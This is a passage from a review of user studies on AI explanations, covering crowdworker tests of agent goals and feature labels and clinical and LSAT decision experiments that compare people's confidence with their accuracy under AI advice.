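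The team separately tested what the model used by removing a concept from its representation of a sentence and having a small classifier read the result. For RoBERTa, an older language model, the classifier's accuracy on film reviews fell by 93% when the concept came from CLVQ-VAE and 29% when it came from clustering. For Llama 2, the two methods were about equal, at 13% and 14%.

The study also used only 19 sentences. Garg and colleagues cite the kappa of 0.864 as strong statistical evidence that their small study was reliable. It is good evidence that other annotators would read these clouds the same way, but it also means each extra annotator added little new information, so the comparison depends more on the 19 sentences than on the 266 guesses.

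### Confidence in guesses about a game-playing agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, went further by reporting how often people were right at each level of confidence. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards. They trained four agents to play the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man*, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and the last for losing a life quickly.

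A hundred crowdworkers each answered 16 questions, four for each explanation method. They saw a moment from the game and an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals it had. The team paired every game screen with explanations of all four agents, so the screen alone gave nothing away and guessing would produce 25% correct answers. The explanations took four forms:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training (53.0% correct)
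- a description and chart of the rewards predicted for the next 40 steps (34.9%)
- a sentence naming the agent's next action (28.7%)
- a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action (22.5%)

Only the video helped with every goal. The reward chart worked well for the agent that lost lives on purpose, where 50.5% of answers were correct, because that agent was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people using the chart did little better than chance.

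The next table gives the share of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets. The last column is the area under the curve calculated from these counts, where 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
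| Video | 80% (5) | 31% (32) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) | 0.56 |
| Reward chart | 56% (16) | 31% (72) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) | 0.51 |
| Next action | 56% (9) | 29% (42) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) | 0.47 |
| Heat map | 21% (14) | 17% (83) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) | 0.53 |

Even with the video, the best of the four, a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one only slightly more than half the time. With the next action, very confident answers were right less often than random guesses would be. The high accuracy of some very unconfident answers is probably due to chance, as there were only 44 such answers in the whole study.

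These confidence ratings are not probabilities, but they suggest overconfidence. With the heat map, people felt confident or very confident about 47% of their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. With the next action, the figures were 55% and 28%.

As with the word clouds, people often misread the heat map in the same way. For every goal, the answer they chose most often was wrong. For instance, they mostly mistook the agent that lost lives for one that ate dots, and the dot-eating agent for one that hunted ghosts. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a goal differed from those important to the neural network. These shared mistakes would have made the heat map score better on a measure of agreement.

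After each set of questions, participants rated the method as a whole. The video had the highest rating and the highest accuracy, but the ratings were otherwise a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the next action, although they were right almost twice as often with the video. They gave the reward chart the lowest rating, 3.01, although they were more accurate with it than with any method except the video.

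The next action and the heat map were designed to explain a single move, and an accurate account of one move may be compatible with all four goals. Low scores therefore show that these explanations do not reveal an agent's long-term goal, though they might still help someone check why it turned left. Some participants also said they found the survey or the explanations confusing. With only four questions per method, the study gives a rough measure of any one person's accuracy.

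### Checking explanations of single features

In other studies, people check explanations of small parts of a model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a language model into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A feature might be active on words about mathematics or on misspelt words. Since there are too many features for people to examine, researchers have other language models read the texts that activate each feature and write a short explanation of it.

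In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts check such explanations in an interface designed for the task. The interface covered 16,384 features from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with three explanations of each feature from different language models. The experts sorted the features into five categories. One is for features with good explanations, and two are for features whose explanations miss a pattern in either the form of the words or their context. The last two are for faulty features, which either are active on texts with nothing in common or come in pairs that divide a single concept arbitrarily.

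Cohen's kappa for pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. These values are imprecise because, judging from the total number of features each pair labelled, any two experts had only 16 to 25 in common. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were, with one seeing no real pattern in texts that another ’considered a well-explained feature.

There were no correct answers to check the experts' labels against, so one of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category. The author then chose the final labels after reading the model's reasons. Against this reference, the experts' labels had an average F1 of between 0.60 and 0.65 across the categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference reflects one author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth. The scores therefore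 measure how closely the experts agreed with that author.

Each expert labelled only about 100 features in full, and a classifier extended those labels to the thousands that remained. In all three sessions, between 45% and 51% of features were labelled well explained, and the most common kind of failure was a feature with no coherent pattern. But the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29 against the reference, and similar totals can hide disagreement about which features belong in each category. For rarer failures, the totals themselves differed widely. The number of features whose explanations missed a pattern in the form of the words was 70 in one session, 820 in another and 1,187 in the third.

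Combining the three experts' labels raised the overall score from about 0.40 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with human ones, which corrected a net 158 labels across the three sessions. Majority voting, which relies on agreement between experts, applied to only 33 features and corrected a net nine labels.

The order in which the experts read the texts and the explanations also affected their judgement. The interface displayed phrases that the explanations shared, and one expert read these before the texts. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations, then accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three labels this way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to cling to the first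 information one receives, and saw no sign of it in the two experts who read the texts first. They recommend that interfaces show the evidence before the explanations.

Explanations of features can be tested against a known answer, in a way that closely resembles forward simulation. Someone reads the explanation and predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and the predictions are then checked against the model's actual activity. Kim and colleagues included scores from a test of this kind in their interface, although a language model made the predictions. Two of the three experts said that the scores had little or no influence on their decisions, and the third consulted them but never changed a label as a result. One of the experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature became active, which would have let people run the test themselves.

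## Experiments that check confidence against correct answers

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers use questions with known answers, such as exam questions or past school results. In the basic design, they randomly assign people to work alone, with the model's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation.

The researcher also analyses the questions that the model got right separately from those it got wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept a model's yes-or-no answers 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the answers are right. Their accuracy then rises by 10 points where the model is right and falls by 10 where it is wrong. The average gain is 6 points if the model is right 80% of the time, and zero if it is right half the time. Two researchers could therefore test the same explanation method on the same people and disagree about whether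 it works because they chose different questions.

### Following a more accurate model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to improve decisions, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, used models that were more accurate than the people they advised. In all seven experiments for which they give full figures, the model alone did better than people with its help. In one, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone reached 87.0%. When the model is more accurate, people can improve simply by copying it more often, so the gain does not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

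Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran another of the seven experiments. On their nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Their main finding was that neither results on a simplified task, such as guessing the model's prediction (forward simulation), nor subjective ratings predicted how well people made the real decisions, so forward simulation cannot replace a test of those decisions. People could also prefer one explanation but decide better with another.

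Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments, choosing questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence in that answer.

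On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model did not raise accuracy further (88%). None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly further on any of the three tasks.

The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on the book reviews, and so may have learned to rely on the model less.

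They also tried explanations that changed with the model's confidence. These covered only the model's chosen answer unless it was unsure, in which case they also made a case for the runner-up. This made people less likely to accept the model's answers when it was unsure about them, but it did not significantly improve people's accuracy. People still had to notice the model's confident mistakes and, when they rejected an answer, find the right one.

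Participants liked these explanations, at least when an expert had written them. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw expert explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The figures were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, and 65% and 49% for book reviews. Someone relying on these ratings would have judged the explanations useful on all three tasks, but none of the explanations led to significantly better decisions.

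### Confidence in right and wrong advice

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as well as accuracy. In their preregistered experiment, 257 medical students in China each chose one of five medicines in 15 cases. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw the model's reasoning. No separate group worked without help, but each student's first answer shows what they thought before the advice.

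The model was right in about 73% of cases, whereas the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions in a preliminary test. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points that a student gave to the right medicine. They calculate confidence from the same points, by squaring each share and adding the squares, rather than asking students how sure they feel. Confidence ranges from 0.2, when a student divides the points equally, to 1, when a student puts them all on one medicine.

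With this score, average confidence should equal average accuracy if students are well calibrated. Suppose a student gives one medicine 90% and another 10%. If those probabilities are right, the student will on average have given the correct medicine 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the points, which is also the student's confidence score.

The table gives accuracy and confidence without explanations and then with them, both as percentages.

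| Advice | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right (73% of cases) | 87.4 → 93.7 | 89.0 → 92.2 |
| Wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3 → 9.4 | 84.0 → 88.6 |
| All cases | 67.9 → 71.2 | 87.7 → 91.2 |

Across all cases, accuracy rose by 3.3 points and confidence by 3.5. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded, correctly, that the explanations helped on average. But the students were overconfident by about 20 points in both conditions, so the explanations did not reduce their overconfidence.

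When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and raised confidence by 4.6. They also reduced the difference in confidence between cases with right and wrong advice from 5.0 points to 3.6, so a supervisor would have found it harder to tell from the students' confidence which cases needed checking.

The effects were larger when the student and the model initially disagreed. When the student's first choice was right and the advice was wrong, accuracy after the advice was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When the first choice was wrong and the advice was right, accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one. Explanations therefore lowered accuracy in the first case about as much as they raised it in the second, by 14.4 and 13.8 percentage points.

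Khanna and colleagues also estimate how much the students trusted the model by calculating how accurate it would have to be to justify the changes they made to their answers. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if the model were right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.9% for students who saw none, so the explanations added only about 4 points. The paper at one point attributes to explanations the whole gap of about 15 points between 88.2% and the model's actual accuracy, but most of that gap was present without them.

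Half of the students received a single recommendation, and the others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to protect students from bad advice. Instead, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation. They conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could easily be chance.

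Accuracy was also higher with probabilities than with a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities and explanations gave 11.6% of their points to the right medicine. Students who saw a single recommendation gave it 7.3% with an explanation and 10.4% without one. The probabilities may have helped because the advice's second choice was sometimes the right medicine.

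### Making the explanations more persuasive

Khanna and colleagues think explanations of wrong advice do harm because language models write equally fluent reasoning for right and wrong answers, while readers take good reasoning as a sign of a good answer. They assume this in their mathematical model, and the experiment did not measure how convincing each explanation was. If they are right, more persuasive wording might do more harm.

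In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw GPT-4o's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they had been right.

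The researchers registered three hypotheses before the experiment:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People will be less accurate with more persuasive explanations | Not supported: accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups |
| People will follow the model more often with more persuasive explanations | Supported only in part: people followed it more with neutral explanations than with no explanation, but extreme persuasion did not increase this further |
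| Confidence will be a poorer guide to accuracy with more persuasive explanations | Not supported: the relationship was much the same in all groups |

Marusich and colleagues call the third measure calibration, but strictly it measures discrimination, because the ratings are not probabilities. Confidence was higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, more clearly for income than for school results. The explanations did not affect this relationship. Feedback after each decision may have helped people correct their confidence as they went along, but moderators seldom find out so quickly whether they were right.

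In an exploratory analysis, the team found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. This would explain why accuracy stayed flat, when relying more on a model that is right 70% of the time would normally improve it. For example, if explanations make people follow 2% more of the right predictions and 5% more of the wrong ones, the two effects almost cancel out.

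Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only once the full explanation was on the screen. About 23% of people did better than the model with either kind of persuasive explanation, compared with about 31% with neutral explanations or none, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment provides little evidence that persuasive wording does additional harm, though a plain, fluent explanation was enough to make people follow the model more.

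### When explanations help people catch mistakes

The best evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students ten difficult questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test, and paid them for each correct answer. Each question had four possible answers, and every student saw the one ChatGPT-5 had chosen. The researchers had selected the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. The others also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, explanations written by experts, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each possible answer.

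| What students saw | Right answers | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with the prediction alone, and by at least 17 points compared with the other kinds of help. All these differences were statistically significant. Students who saw only the prediction would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had copied it every time.

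Students who always followed the model would have scored 60%, because it got six of the ten questions right. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students scored higher than that because they rejected many of its wrong answers and found the right ones, so blind trust cannot explain the result. About 16 points of the 24-point gain came from the six questions that the model got right, and 8 came from the four that it got wrong. In the medical experiment, by contrast, explanations lowered students' accuracy whenever the advice was wrong.

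The students' opinions matched their performance. They rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant. A researcher relying on these ratings would have chosen the method that worked best. The result shows that opinions of an explanation can be a good guide to its value. But Cohen and colleagues did not ask students in this experiment how confident they were in their answers, so the result does not show whether confidence is also a good guide.

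The gain on the model's mistakes is less certain than the overall gain. When the model was wrong, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 38 of 80 decisions right, compared with 22 of 80 for those who saw only the prediction. The paper reports the same test statistic for this measure as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

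### Why the explanations worked

Surprisingly, ChatGPT-5's explanations did much better than the experts'. Bansal and colleagues had prepared the expert explanations by shortening a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers. The book did not explain the wrong answers, so they wrote an argument for each one in the same tone. The explanations were therefore designed to make a wrong answer sound about as reasonable as a right one, which gives readers little help in catching a mistake.

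The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 different instructions, asking it to describe each of the four choices in a sentence or two and say how it related to the question. Students saw this text unedited, so they could probably compare the model's explanation of its own choice with its explanations of the others. A student might notice that another answer fitted the argument better. But the experiment did not compare explanations of all four answers with explanations of one, so the reason could also be that ChatGPT-5's explanations were clearer or more accurate.

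Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and people work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options. In an experiment with 100 students, those who saw a model's prediction did much better than those who worked alone. Adding a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, or the model's probabilities did not significantly improve performance further. People corrected fewer of the model's mistakes with written explanations than with any other kind of help, although these differences were not significant either.

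The groups in this experiment solved different sets of ten puzzles because the researchers chose each set so that the relevant model was right on six. Some of the differences between groups may therefore reflect how hard the puzzles were.

A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle measured confidence. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then saw a model's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but did not make them more accurate. A student's first answer differed from the model's 206 times. In the 108 cases where the model was right, students answered 70 correctly after seeing the prediction and 67 after seeing the explanation. In the 98 cases where it was wrong, they answered 33 correctly at both points.

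This is the clearest case of explanations raising confidence without improving decisions, but the experiment was small. Students also always saw the explanation last, and no group took a second look at the puzzles without one, so some of the added confidence may have come from having longer to think.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words explain visual patterns poorly because the reader has to translate them back into shapes. The model may also have been part of the problem, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that wrote the explanations, sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. The researchers therefore added the correct counts to some of its prompts. The visual and law experiments differed in both model and task, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

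### When confidence rises along with accuracy

These experiments suggest that explanations are more likely to help when people can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an explanation of it. But a student who does not know what a medicine does cannot tell whether an explanation of its benefits is sound. Even a careful reader cannot tell whether a particular pupil passed a class, because the facts in the table do not determine the answer.

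However, people may not check an explanation even when they can. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not help on law questions, even though participants could have checked them against the text. When asked how they had used the AI's information, only 2% of those who had answered law questions described using the explanations to check its reasoning. Checking an argument takes effort, and it may be easier to compare four short descriptions than to find the flaw in one.

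The share of wrong advice matters too. In the medical experiment, explanations increased confidence by 3.2 points when the advice was right and 4.6 when it was wrong, but they raised accuracy only when it was right. If students reacted in the same way to a better or worse model, the overall effects would be:

| Advice that is right | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points | +3.3 points |
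| 73% | +3.3 points | +3.6 points |
| 60% | +1.8 points | +3.8 points |
| 44% | 0 points | +4.0 points |
| 30% | −1.5 points | +4.2 points |

Confidence rises by a similar amount in every row, even where accuracy falls. Confidence is a reasonable guide to the effect of explanations only if the model is usually right, and the researcher cannot learn whether it is from the confidence ratings. The real gap between confidence and accuracy could be smaller, since people who kept receiving bad advice might start to ignore it.

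The effect of fluent writing is harder to judge. Khanna and colleagues predict that newer models will make the problem worse by defending wrong answers even more convincingly. But ChatGPT-5 is newer than the model they tested, and its explanations helped students catch its mistakes on the law questions. Good writing may make flaws easier to see for readers who can check the argument, but may only make the answer look more reliable to those who can't. None of the experiments tested this directly by presenting the same reasons in both fluent and clumsy prose.

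### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments reports how closely participants agreed with each other. In Bansal et al. and Cohen et al., "agreement" usually means how often people gave the same answer as the model. Bansal et al. do report an average kappa of 0.71, but it measures agreement between two researchers who sorted participants' comments into categories.

The medical experiment comes closest to measuring agreement. Khanna and colleagues observe that students relied on the model to more similar degrees when they saw explanations, and suggest that explanations make doctors' responses more uniform. But two students can rely on the model equally and still choose different medicines.

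Average accuracy gives only a range for how often participants agreed. On the six law questions that the model got right, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations averaged 89.2% accuracy, so a pair of them chose the same answer between 79% and 92% of the time. For students who saw only the prediction, the range is 41% to 93%, because they may all have struggled with the same questions or with different ones. The explanations could therefore have greatly increased agreement or left it almost unchanged.

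## Studies of professionals doing their own work

Professionals bring knowledge to an explanation that crowdworkers usually lack. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has black dots at its edge can look for the dots and judge whether they matter. Professionals also have deadlines and habits that can affect how they use explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), describes interviews with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that took too long to read or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought. An explanation that works for crowdworkers, whose only task is to complete the study, may therefore fail in a clinic.

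Experts' time is expensive, so samples are usually small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. The largest had 118 participants, but the review describes them as non-experts.

To get the most from a few experts, researchers often have them judge the same cases first without help and later with it. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of the help from the benefit of practice. The correct answer can also be hard to establish. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but only other radiologists can say whether a radiologist's report is a good one.

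### Fraud reviewers and feature scores

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, avoided some of these problems. The team, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The correct answers were known, and the team varied the explanations at random.

For each case, reviewers saw a model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores. A Shapley score is the average change in the model's output when a feature's value becomes known, across every order in which the features could become known. Short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" described the scores. Reviewers decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

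Calculating a Shapley score requires a substitute for the features that are not yet known. The team compared eight versions that differed only in this substitute. Some reviews came without an explanation. The rest of the display stayed the same, so these reviews presumably still showed the model's score, which would make them a prediction-only condition.

The table compares each version against having no explanation. An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions, or higher confidence ratings, were more likely with the explanation. The brackets show 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

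| Version and its substitute for unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: the value zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Mean: the average value | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Uniform: any value in a set range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Marginal: values taken together from other cases | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
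| Joint-marginal: values taken separately from other cases | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Conditional: values from similar cases | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Counterfactual: values that would change the model's output | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Filtered conditional: values from cases with certain model scores | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, and the odds ratios for accuracy fall on both sides of 1. The odds ratios for confidence are all above 1, and four of their intervals exclude 1, one only barely. If reviewers without explanations felt strongly confident about half of the cases, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean that reviewers with explanations felt strongly confident about 61%.

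All eight estimates use the same reviews without explanations as their baseline. If reviewers happened to be unusually hesitant in those reviews, every version would seem to raise confidence. But that could not explain why the conditional version raised it so much more than the uniform one.

The intervals for accuracy are wide. If reviewers made the right decision 80% of the time without explanations, the interval for the conditional version would run from 73% to 85%. The study therefore found no evidence of better decisions but cannot rule out a useful improvement or a harmful effect.

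Reviewers also said whether each explanation was clear or confusing, and their answers did not match the explanations' effects on their confidence. They found the joint-marginal version the clearest, but its effect on confidence was uncertain. They found the filtered conditional version more confusing than average, but were more confident with it than with no explanation.

The study also measured formal properties of the explanations, as in functionally-grounded evaluation. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations, which concentrate on fewer features, were associated with lower confidence.

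Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias (overreliance). This interpretation goes somewhat beyond their results, because they do not report whether explanations made reviewers follow the model's wrong verdicts more often.

Their analysis suggests that reviewers' confidence followed the model's visible uncertainty more closely than its actual errors. Reviewers were much less confident when the model was uncertain (odds ratio 0.44), but hardly less accurate after adjusting for the size of the model's error. When the error was larger, they were far less likely to be right (odds ratio 0.19) but only slightly less confident (odds ratio 0.80).

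The study provides less evidence about professionals than its setting suggests. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the paper does not report the effect of explanations on those five separately. Only one of the five datasets contained real card payments, and the others concerned pregnancy risk, income and two kinds of credit.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, each judged whether the moles in 15 images were melanomas or harmless. Biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses.

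The clinicians first judged the images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's diagnosis, and after at least two more weeks, they judged them with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and outlined where the system had found them. The system diagnosed melanoma only when it detected at least two features typical of melanoma, so the features it named helped determine its diagnosis.

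Working alone, clinicians had a balanced accuracy of 66.2%. This measure averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that they diagnosed correctly. The table shows their results with help.

| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Diagnoses that matched the AI's | 77.1% | 79.5% |
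| Diagnoses that matched the AI's when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The explanation added less than 1 point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians became more accurate and 34 less accurate.

Chanda and colleagues report that confidence was 12.25% higher with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone (95% interval 9.06 to 15.74), but the average ratings in their table rose by only about 3.5%. The figures probably differ because the team calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the changes. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average rating stays at 6, but the average percentage change is +25%. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but it was probably much smaller than 12.25%.

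The fixed order also makes it hard to say what caused the rise. By the time the clinicians saw explanations, they were judging the same moles for the third time and using the AI for the second. Nobody had told them that the images were the same, but some may have recognised them, and all had had more practice. They had also watched a video on interpreting the explanations.

The explanations also showed clinicians for the first time how certain the AI was. The AI's certainty cannot fully explain their higher confidence, because their average confidence rating also rose, from 7.47 to 7.69, for moles on which the AI was unsure.

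Clinicians followed the AI's advice slightly more often when it came with an explanation. The increase was larger when the AI was wrong, at 4.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so this is weak evidence of overreliance. It is consistent with Khanna and colleagues' finding that medical students made less accurate decisions when wrong advice came with reasons.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, tended to gain slightly more accuracy from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Accuracy fell most in the group that reported rarely using the technique. These results fit the idea that an explanation helps people who know enough to check it, although the correlation is weak.

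When they worked alone, the clinicians had also picked the features that supported their diagnoses. On a scale from 0 to 1, two clinicians' reasons for the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average. The AI's reasons overlapped with the clinicians' by about the same amount, 0.27. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the AI more if its reasons were similar to their own (correlation 0.23). This correlation did not hold for harmless moles.

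Several clinicians judged each mole, so the data could also show whether explanations made their diagnoses more alike. The paper does not report that comparison.

### Agreement between doctors who use AI

Researchers who study how doctors read scans sometimes measure agreement. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two senior radiologists, one junior radiologist and two emergency physicians look for fractures in 82 hip X-rays of children under eight. The doctors read the X-rays first without help and then, four weeks later, with an AI system that drew a box around any suspected fracture and gave a confidence score. Surgeons had already established the correct answers from the X-rays, follow-up examinations and, where available, CT scans.

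| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, all five doctors | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy of the three less experienced doctors | 73% | 82% |
| Mean confidence of those three (out of 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Agreement, accuracy and confidence rose together. The accuracy and confidence of the two senior radiologists hardly changed, so kappa probably rose because the other three came closer to them and to each other.

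Better accuracy could explain the whole rise in agreement. If the five doctors had made their mistakes independently, the numbers of fractures and healthy hips that each identified correctly would imply a kappa of about 0.29 without AI and 0.45 with it. The reported values are higher, presumably because some X-rays were hard for everyone. But the reported kappa rose by 0.12, less than the expected 0.16, so there is no sign here that the doctors agreed more by adopting the same mistakes.

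This does not show that the doctors could tell good advice from bad. The AI alone was right on 88% of the X-rays, so the three less experienced doctors would have done better by copying it every time. Huo and colleagues do not report how often the doctors followed the AI on the ten X-rays it got wrong. The doctors also always worked alone before working with the AI, and with only five doctors, the 0.12 rise in kappa is an imprecise estimate.

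The study tested AI assistance as a whole and did not isolate the effect of an explanation. The box showed doctors both that there might be a fracture and where to look, and no condition gave them the prediction alone.

A study of cancer scans shows why it helps to include bad advice on purpose. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, Frood, Willaime and colleagues (2024) had nine radiologists report on 15 scans of people with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Six weeks later, the radiologists reported on the same scans using software that outlined the suspected disease. The outlines were correct in five scans. The researchers had added healthy areas to the outlines in another five, and had left out some of the disease in the last five.

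The radiologists became more confident that they had identified the disease, whether the outlines were right or wrong. The quality of their reports did not change significantly. Assessors who did not know which reports were AI-assisted scored both reports the same in 121 of 135 pairs, the assisted report higher in five and lower in nine.

Trainees missed the errors in the outlines in 13 of 30 readings, and consultants missed them in 6 of 58. Both groups were less likely to notice an added area than a missing one. Readers may accept a mark already on the screen more easily than they overlook disease they would have searched for anyway.

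The radiologists' higher confidence on scans with wrong outlines suggests that they were responding more to getting help than to its accuracy. But they were also seeing every scan for the second time, and familiarity would have raised their confidence with all three kinds of outline. As in the hip-fracture study, the researchers tested AI assistance, so the results do not show the effect of explanations.

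### What explanations add to AI advice

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues count how often explanations improved various outcomes in medical imaging. The table includes only the studies that measured an outcome directly, for instance with a rating scale or a test of diagnostic accuracy.

| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
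| Quality of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust or confidence improved in 73% of the studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 68%. The review counts each outcome separately, so these figures don't show whether the two usually improve together. Its lists include 24 studies that measured both, but don't give the number in which confidence rose while decisions stayed the same. The review also groups trust in the AI with confidence, although a doctor can trust an AI more without feeling surer of a diagnosis.

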